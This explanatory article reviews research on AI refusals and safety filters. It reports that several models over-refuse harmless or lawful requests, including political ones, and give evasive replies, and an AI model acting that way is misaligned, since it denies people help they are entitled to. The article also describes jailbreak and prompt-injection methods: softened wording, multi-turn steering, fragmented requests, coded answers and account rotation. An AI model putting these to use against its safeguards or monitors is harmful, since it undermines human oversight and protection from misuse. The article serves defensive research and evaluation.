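| Doubao | 97% | 69% | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 88% | 58% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 88% | 68% | 39% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 74% | 84% | 77% |

The four Chinese models averaged 75% in English, compared with 41% for the four American ones. But country of origin does not reliably predict a single model's rate, since GPT-4o had a higher rate in English than three of the Chinese models.

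A model's refusal rate also barely predicted how well its refusals held up. Claude and Qwen refused the same share of the 58 requests, but in English the program recovered 8% of the answers Claude had refused to give and 68% of those Qwen had. Gemini's low porosity may partly reflect how few requests it refused, as with the lenient model above.

Porosity also varied widely by language. Claude's was about four times as high in Chinese as in English. DeepSeek had the most porous refusals of the eight in English but the second least porous in French. A developer who tested only in English would have misjudged both. Liu and colleagues describe the attack results as preliminary, so only large differences in the table, like these, mean much.

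### Why refusals depend on wording

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, which the model can learn to associate with refusing too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the harm from such requests and keeping everything else. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office became a question about retrieving them legally and securely.

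A version of Llama 3 with its original safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless questions before safety training and 71% afterwards. Xue and colleagues then rewrote the questions to resemble the training examples less and less, and refusals fell to 45%. The questions were harmless in every wording, so the difference came from how closely they resembled the training data.

How refusals are written in the training data also seems to matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training responses that only explain why a request is harmful with responses that put a stock refusal before the explanation. The model trained on explanations alone relied on meaningful parts of the request in over 97% of cases, while the one trained with the stock refusal added relied on less relevant cues in about 90% of cases.

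People whose work involves dangerous-sounding language get more refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a US competition. Three older models refused 31% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11% of the rest. The requests with these words probably also involved riskier-looking tasks, so vocabulary may explain only part of the gap. A list of suspicious words predicted refusals barely better than chance, whereas a numerical summary of the whole prompt predicted them well. The models were apparently reacting to each prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests.

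The same weakness can let harmful requests through if they look unlike the training examples. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways that differed only in how openly they stated their aim. Human annotators and two language models checked that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit, with eight tries at each request.

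Karne graded each answer against the original request, because a less explicit request might also be a milder one that the model is right to answer. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest form and answered in a softer one, 86% produced at least one answer that two automated graders both rated harmful.

### Whether filters judge paraphrases consistently

A separate filter would help if it caught the wordings that the model answered. Karne tested four safety classifiers that read text and three monitors that read Gemma's activations, each set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past each filter in a wording that the model answered.

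| Monitor | Flagged, least explicit | Flagged, most explicit | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of blunt requests but missed 93% of the requests for which a developer would have needed it. A developer who tested it only on blunt requests would therefore overestimate how well it works.

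Combining monitors hardly helped. In the Gandalf experiment the defences often failed on different prompts, but here 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. When either monitor in a pair could block a request, no pair did better than the best single monitor with false positives held at 1%.

Karne also tested the cause by steering Qwen3Guard. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect wordings raised the share of indirect requests it flagged from 26% to 100%, without changing the text. A vector built from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This suggests the classifier treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, at least in part, though Karne steered only one classifier.

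Filters that check a model's answers are inconsistent too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased answers and fed them to six safety classifiers. In their example, one classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41 and labelled it unsafe. When a classifier rated an answer safe with high confidence, a paraphrase changed the label in under 1% of cases. When it rated an answer unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase changed the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the classifier. Some of these rates are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that there were few unsafe answers and that the exact figures are uncertain. Changes from unsafe to safe matter more, because each one lets through an answer that the filter would otherwise have blocked.

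The refusal rate, the usual measure of over-refusal, does not show whether a model treats similar prompts consistently. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts by paraphrasing 2,000 originals. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure is indirect. It rises with differences in wording between refused and answered prompts, so it may also pick up prompts that were poorly matched. It still shows why two models with the same refusal rate can feel very different to use.

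### What more consistent filters cost

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings. The filter then caught 98% of new harmful requests that used the least explicit wording and that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%, because such wording had appeared only in harmful training examples. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, that false-positive rate fell to 1.1% and the filter still caught 89%.

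The retrained filter flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before retraining. A further version reduced this to 5%, but caught only 23% of harmful requests framed persuasively, down from 36% for the previous version.

Pinneri and Louizos instead trained classifiers to give every paraphrase of an answer a similar score. The training needs no human labels, and it cut the average rate at which paraphrasing changed the larger Llama Guard's label from 45% to 25%. Accuracy on a standard safety test rose slightly for five of the six classifiers. The benefit did not fully carry over to unfamiliar styles such as legal language, where paraphrases changed the larger Llama Guard's label on safe answers more often after training (10%) than before (6%).

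### Honest users reword too

If filters will remain somewhat inconsistent, a developer might watch for people who keep rewording refused requests, but honest users do this too. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student asks the chatbot why it is qualified for a job in a residential building, and it replies that it has no personal qualifications. The student then asks how to answer the question and gets a usable outline. Another student insults ChatGPT and leaves when it cannot fulfil a request.

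Repeating the question unchanged would usually not have helped. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six recent models had refused and sent them to the same models four more times, unaltered. Only 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan treats these as order-of-magnitude figures because they depend heavily on how one counts borderline responses. An honest user who wants an answer therefore has good reason to change the wording.

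Suppose a million people each send one request, and 1,000 of them are attackers. The model refuses all the attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else, or 9,990 people. If every attacker rewords their request and 40% of the wrongly refused users do too, then 3,996 of the 4,996 people who reword are honest. A developer who treated rewording as hostile would be wrong about four times out of five.

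Waiting for a second refusal helps less here than waiting for a second flag did in the Gandalf example, because that example assumed independent errors and a reworded question is still about the same topic. In the data from Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 33% of the prompts most similar to a refused one, compared with 12% of those most similar to an answered one. If the model again refuses 95% of the attackers and a third of the honest users who reword, honest users make up 58% of the people with two refusals.

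Persistence is still useful evidence, especially since some attackers spread a request over several rounds. Developers could sensibly use it to trigger a slower, more accurate check of the request, because an unnecessary check harms an honest user far less than a suspended account does. They could also reduce the need to reword by explaining why a request was refused. Users can't easily guess the reason, and in the competition data even claiming to have permission was associated with more refusals. An explanation would help attackers too, so it suits an over-cautious writing assistant better than a filter against biological weapons.

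### When getting an answer is not the harm

The porosity formula doesn't account for whether the model was right to refuse. If a user rewords a refused request to help rig an election until the model answers, the control has failed. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, and there many of the refusals themselves look like failures.

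The requests were identical except for the place and government they named. The four Chinese models refused 86% of those about China and 24% of those about other countries. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

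The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to help one person write criticism of a government, with no organising involved. But when asked only to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues did not run their attacker on these lawful requests, so nobody knows how porous those refusals are. A monitor that counted only refusals and retries could not distinguish someone who reworded a lawful request until it was answered from someone who did the same to get help with a coup. A developer who wants to use porosity as a safety measure therefore has to decide first which requests the model should refuse, and calculate porosity only for those.

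Controls that users can get around also affect people unequally. Liu and colleagues compare them to the friction in Chinese internet censorship, which deters most people but not determined ones. Friction may be enough against casual misuse, but when applied to lawful requests, it mainly stops people who ask once and accept the answer. Some of them may not notice the control, because they never see a refusal, and so have little reason to reword the request. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models gave evasive or heavily qualified replies, rather than refusals, to about 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English.

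## Safeguards tested against an attacker who keeps trying

The porosity test allowed its program 64 attempts at each refused request, but many published tests of safeguards allow only one. In a static evaluation, a researcher sends a fixed list of known attacks, once each, and reports the share that succeed. In an adaptive evaluation, a person or program uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original tests of most of the 12 had found success rates near zero.

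An attacker's success rate may be high after many attempts because they had more chances, learned from their failures, or steered the model over a long conversation. The rate alone does not show which of these helped, but the choice of safeguard depends on it. A limit on attempts, for example, does little against an attacker who needs only two or three.

### Fifteen rounds against a model with no memory

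*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In each scenario, a model does a routine job while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. In another, the model is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. A program checks the output for one specific failure, such as accepting the paper or revealing the password.

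The attacker is also a language model. It receives its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the checker. The defender starts a fresh session every round, so it has no memory of earlier rounds. Each contest ends at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. There were five contests for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. The table shows the share of contests the attackers had won by each round.

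| Rounds allowed | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A developer who stopped testing after one round would have concluded that all three models were almost perfectly secure. The overall attack success rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to limit computation. Fifteen rounds is also far less testing than the hours that testers have spent on some deployed systems.

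However, the scenario design partly explains the contrast between one round and 15. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, which would tend to exclude scenarios where the first attempt works. The results show that a one-round test can miss a real weakness, but not how often this happens in ordinary products.

The exact rates also depend on the scoring. The conference listing by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, but they have since revised those figures. A broader check that counts protected text anywhere in the output, even in a refusal, gives 15.2% for Opus, 10.8% for GPT-5.4 and 22.2% for Gemini. On that check, Opus looks worse than GPT-5.4 instead of slightly better.

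Successes also varied widely by scenario. Two scenarios produced 17 of the 25 successes against Opus, and 14 produced none. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, the defending Opus lost 38 of 60 contests in the password scenario and Gemini lost 12, while in the paper-acceptance scenario Opus lost none and Gemini lost 47. An average across scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do at any one job.

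### How far repetition alone can go

The earlier formula for blind tries, $1-(1-p)^N$, assumes $N$ independent tries with the same chance $p$ of success. At 0.5% per try, at least one of 200 tries succeeds 63% of the time. But if each try has a 5% chance against 10% of targets and no chance against the rest, the average chance on one try is still 0.5%, yet the overall success rate can never exceed 10%. The curve is different again for an attacker who learns. The last row below assumes that the chance starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure.

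| How the chances are spread | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target yields at 0.5% per try | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10% of targets yield at 5% per try, the rest never | 0.5% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Chance rises after each failure | 0.5% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

A one-try test gives the same result in all three cases. More generally, if target $i$ yields with a fixed probability $\theta_i$ on each try, expected success across targets is

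$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\big] \le 1-(1-\bar\theta)^N,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $\theta_i$. Differences between targets can only lower the curve. A result above this limit is therefore a sign of learning, or of some other change in the odds between tries.

In practice, attackers' success rates level off with repeated tries. According to The Decoder, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100, so some targets were evidently much harder than others.

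Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, success is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

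where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more targets are nearly immune and the more slowly success rises. With 100 tries per target, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within about 2 percentage points on average.

For Opus 4.5, the share of targets that held out fell from 66.4% after ten tries to 37% after 100, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. If the same law continued to apply, attacks would succeed against about 79% of targets after 1,000 tries. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it is far more informative than the one-try success rate of 4.7%.

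The number of tries can change which attack looks strongest. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that simple random changes to a prompt did worse than a more sophisticated attack after one try, but better after 15.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 100 times each without changing the wording. On a single try, neither of their two judges counted any successes. Over 100 tries, a simple check for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, while a language model that scored the content did so for 25. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent or off the subject. If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 100 harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of counting at least one false success in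 100 harmless answers.

How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% by the 200th, according to Anthropic results reported by VentureBeat. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-try figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without those safeguards. Later models do better. In another Gray Swan test, success within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

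### A layered defence with one try and with ten

In the Gandalf data, combining defences helped because they often failed on different prompts, but the players had not had a chance to adapt to the combination. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, gave their attacker that chance. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 harmful requests and three defences:

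- a reminder, placed after the user's message, to refuse harmful requests
- spotlighting, which puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat the text inside as data
- a layered defence that uses both and then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context, replacing it with a refusal if it looks harmful

The static test sent each benchmark prompt once. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could read the replies. The last two columns show how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous.

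| Defence | Qwen: one try | Qwen: ten tries | Llama: one try | Llama: ten tries | Qwen: false refusals | Llama: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The layered defence worked best on both models, but on Qwen it still failed on nearly half the requests. On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting looked equally good after one try, but after ten, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder, so the static test was a poor guide to choosing between them. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can more easily argue a model out of treating a message as data than out of following a plain safety rule.

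Better security came with disproportionately more false refusals. On Qwen, for each extra percentage point of false refusals, adaptive attack success fell by 11.7 points with the reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the layered defence. These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so most users would see fewer refusals than the table shows.

The answer check seems to add more protection for each false refusal than the input defences do. It caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. On Qwen it also cut one-try attack success from 18.3% to 9.7%, whereas using both input defences instead of spotlighting alone had cut it by only 2 points. Combining a single input defence with the answer check might therefore keep most of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination against the adaptive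 attacker. The check's reliability also depends on the model that performs it, which may be why ten tries raised attack success by 35 points on Qwen and 8 on Llama.

An earlier version tried to spare ordinary users the input defences by applying them only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Stickland and colleagues proposed restricting activation steering to suspicious prompts, which could fail in the same way.

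Some security improvements affect ordinary users much less. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which teams built their own defences around the same small model. Against attacks from the other teams, the organisers' basic defence failed 29.6% of the time and one team's failed 8.5% of the time. Both handled about 97% of ordinary tasks at the first attempt. Across teams, attack success and ordinary performance were almost uncorrelated. However, the ordinary tasks came from different scenarios and may have involved earlier versions of the defences, so this is only moderate evidence that security can improve with little loss of ordinary performance.

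Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph to the frontier models' instructions, telling them to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. The attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in the paper-acceptance scenario, where attackers had previously won 13 of 45 contests, but made no difference in the password scenario, where they won 18 of 45 with and without it. In a small test on ordinary tasks, judges rated 22 of 30 answers helpful without the paragraph and 23 with it. An instruction like this can fix one weakness with little effort, but that is no reason to expect it to protect against others.

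### Repetition, learning and conversation

To separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of learning from the replies, Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack on 100 of the requests to Qwen with the replies hidden. The attacker knew only that each attempt had failed. Against the undefended model, the attack succeeded on 70 requests without the replies and 72 with them, compared with 33 in the static test. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41 without the replies and 48 with them, compared with 11 in the static test. Seeing the replies added little, and the difference it made was not statistically significant in either case.

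Jain and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. Both kinds of attacker had 15 tries. The attacker's ability also mattered. With access to the history, Opus won 11 of 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

The difference between the two studies probably has to do with how often a single attempt works. About one attempt in three succeeded against the undefended Qwen model, so extra attempts were enough to succeed on many more requests. The frontier models in Jain and colleagues' test almost never failed on the first round, so the attacker had much more to gain from learning. The controls also differed. In Jain and colleagues' control, the attacker could not see its past attempts, so it may have kept repeating the same idea. Bayoumi and colleagues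 hid only the replies, and an attacker that remembers its failed attempts can still try something new.

The formula weakly supports this explanation. Across all 945 contests, the first-round success rate was 0.3%. Repetition at that rate could produce at most about 4.7% success after 15 rounds, well below the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues observed. But the first-round figure rests on only three successes, so the true rate could be high enough for repetition alone to explain the whole rise.

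Attack success also depends on the target among more recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, counting a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

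Part of that gap comes from repetition, because an adaptive search sends several prompts while a fixed disguise sends one. Franco tried six disguises per request on Opus 4.8 and got 80 successes in total, so the disguises together worked on at most 1.0% of requests. The adaptive search was still at least eight times as successful, usually within one or two revisions. On Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive prompt written without any feedback succeeded on 7.6% of requests, almost as many as the full search at 8.8%. A well-written first attempt can evidently replace much of the learning from feedback, though Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1.

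*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five conversational attacks, giving each the same number of turns and retries. The method of writing prompts explained most of the variation in success, while refining prompts after failures gave moderate gains. Some attacks lost much of their advantage once every attack had the same budget. Developers should therefore report the attacker's budget and the feedback the attacker received alongside any success rate.

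The effect of conversation itself is the least clear. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). But *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that automated attacks usually worked nearly as well with about half of the earlier messages removed. Those messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask without influencing the model much.

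A conversation can also help the defender. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, attack success across three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. Most of the improvement came from the scenario about extracting tasks from meeting notes, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper-acceptance scenario. The attackers' instructions still described a defender with no memory. Correcting them lowered attack success further, to 15%, so the improvement was not just a result of misinforming the attacker.

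This seems to conflict with the evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations with distressed users, but those users may send hundreds of messages that gradually establish a tone. These attackers made at most 15 attempts at the same goal. When a forged correction follows several failed ones, the earlier attempts are good grounds for distrusting it.

### Memory, rate limits and new accounts

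A filter can use earlier queries even if the model does not. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that group similar queries and judge each group together. An attacker who refines a prompt step by step sends many similar versions, which may look much more suspicious together than apart. Grouping cut the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and another from 80% to 9%, but attacks designed against the grouping reached success rates of up to 100%. Such a filter must also handle honest users who reword a refused question, since their messages will be similar too.

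Rate limits instead reduce the number of tries. How much this helps depends on whether the chance of success is similar across targets or concentrated in a few. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of working on any target at each try, cutting an attacker from 200 tries to 20 lowers the success rate from 63% to 9.5%. If 10% of targets have a 5% chance of being broken at each try and the rest can't be broken, the same limit lowers the success rate only from 10% to 6.4%, because most of the weak targets are broken within the first 20 tries. Limits also do little once someone has found an attack that works. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful input sequences against the same model, 67% of the replays succeeded, compared with 12% against other models.

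New accounts weaken both measures. An attacker who opens one resets any count or history tied to the old account but keeps everything they have learned. Suppose a provider closes an account after three failed attempts, and each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success. One account then gives a 1.5% chance, and 67 accounts restore the 63% chance that 200 tries gave. Those 67 accounts would cost $67 at $1 each, or $3,350 at $50 each. The higher price would stop most casual attackers but not a well-funded company. The nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic closed would have allowed about 15,000 tries under this rule.

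*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes defences that track each user's requests over time. The paper acknowledges that attackers may evade these defences by changing accounts, and discusses identity and payment checks as ways to make this harder. Grouping requests by content could also connect an attacker's accounts if the requests are similar. An attacker can avoid that too by splitting a harmful task into different parts that look harmless.

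*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this last case. It assumes that a provider sees every request and which account sent it, but cannot tell when several accounts belong to one attacker. The paper proves that if the attacker follows a fixed plan and never retries, the best possible defence depends on how honest users behave. The provider can be stricter with new accounts when honest users who need the same kinds of help keep returning under familiar ones, but if honest users also arrive through new accounts, stronger protection must block more of them.

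If a defence may block only a small, fixed share of honest requests, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase, however good the defence is. Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. An attacker that learned only whether each request had passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed approach. In this setting, an attacker can learn something useful from even a bare refusal, so making refusal messages vaguer would not solve the problem.

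The proof applies only when the provider cannot link the accounts and has no other evidence about who is using the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks burden students and independent researchers in the ways already described, and every new customer would have to pay a fee charged for each new account. A provider could limit these burdens by asking for proof of identity or a refundable deposit only before the riskiest kinds of work.

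## Constitutional Classifiers: filters built and tested against attackers

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had been tested only against fixed lists of attacks. Anthropic expected attackers from the start when it built Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the first version on imitation attacks and then paid people to try to break it.

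The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed, accurate answers to nearly every question. An amateur would need such a method to make a weapon, because the work takes many steps and an amateur cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. A single harmful answer is of limited use, so a filter can let some through and still do its job.

### Rules, synthetic data and two filters

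The designers start with a written list of rules, the "constitution", that defines allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests for every kind of content on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. When a new threat appears, the designers can edit the rules and produce new training data.

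Sharma and colleagues found that the list of allowed content was essential for limiting false refusals. They also added harmless requests written by contractors, much as Karne added harmless examples when retraining Qwen3Guard.

They used the data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer without the prompt, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but the software cannot take back words they have already seen. Because the output classifier could miss a coded answer, the designers also trained the input classifier to block prompts that ask for one.

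### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated over two months. Each had to find a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they advertise "over 3,000 hours".

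A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. An answer earned money if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports reached that level on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. No report matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions, and the best participant matched it on six across all their reports.

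That is good evidence against universal jailbreaks, but it says less about single questions. Let $a$ be an attack method, $a(q_j)$ the prompt it produces for question $q_j$, and $f$ equal 1 if the filters fail on that prompt. Then, for $m$ questions,

$$\max_{a}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(a(q_j)) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\max_{a} f(a(q_j)).$$

The left side is the best result one method can achieve across all the questions. The right side is the best result when the attacker can use a different method for each question. In this test the right side was 100% at the half-detail standard, because even the hardest question was answered to that standard in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. A group that pooled its methods could have obtained a substantial answer to every question.

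The scoring may have made the attackers look more successful than they were. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly reworded the questions into something innocuous or drew out very long answers that earned points through length. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, even a model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because so many prompts no longer matched the original question. The rate fell to 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

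One report seemed at first to show a complete success, but it relied on a software error that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Leaving the report out is fair in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. The better-known figure of 0.38% is for a later version. The paper tests three combinations of filter and subject, each in a different way.

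| Version | Subject | Ordinary traffic refused | Attacks used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% | New attacks by 183 people |
| Improved | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% | Saved prompts from the prototype test |
| Improved | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without filters | Machine-generated jailbreaks |

The chemical-weapons version cut the success rate of the machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so chemists would have met more refusals than the average suggests.

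Even for the prototype, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours does not rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. If attackers find them at a constant rate per hour, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one about every 1,600 hours. Ten people working full-time would reach that total in about four weeks.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the filters might set back someone following a long scientific process. Based on the best participant's results, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If all ten steps of a process need detailed answers, the chance of getting them is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It would also overstate the protection if an attacker could fill the gaps from a textbook or somebody else's jailbreak.

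### A public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people made over 300,000 attempts in roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

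Some of the test conditions made the attackers' job easier. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real amateur would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and patched the weaknesses those users found.

Other conditions helped the defence. The attackers had only a week, and Anthropic did not offer prize money until the third day. A trained chemist would also need a grader less. Chance could easily produce one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours after none in 4,720, even if the underlying rate were the same, so the two results hardly conflict.

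Several of the winning methods disguised the answer, for example by replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word. The output classifier could easily miss this because it did not receive the prompt that explained the replacement.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing confirmed the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic researchers presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes two kinds of attack that beat the separate filters. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, and the model puts them back together. The input classifier misses the request because it never appears whole in the prompt. In the other, the model answers in riddles or substitute words that make sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier doesn't receive.

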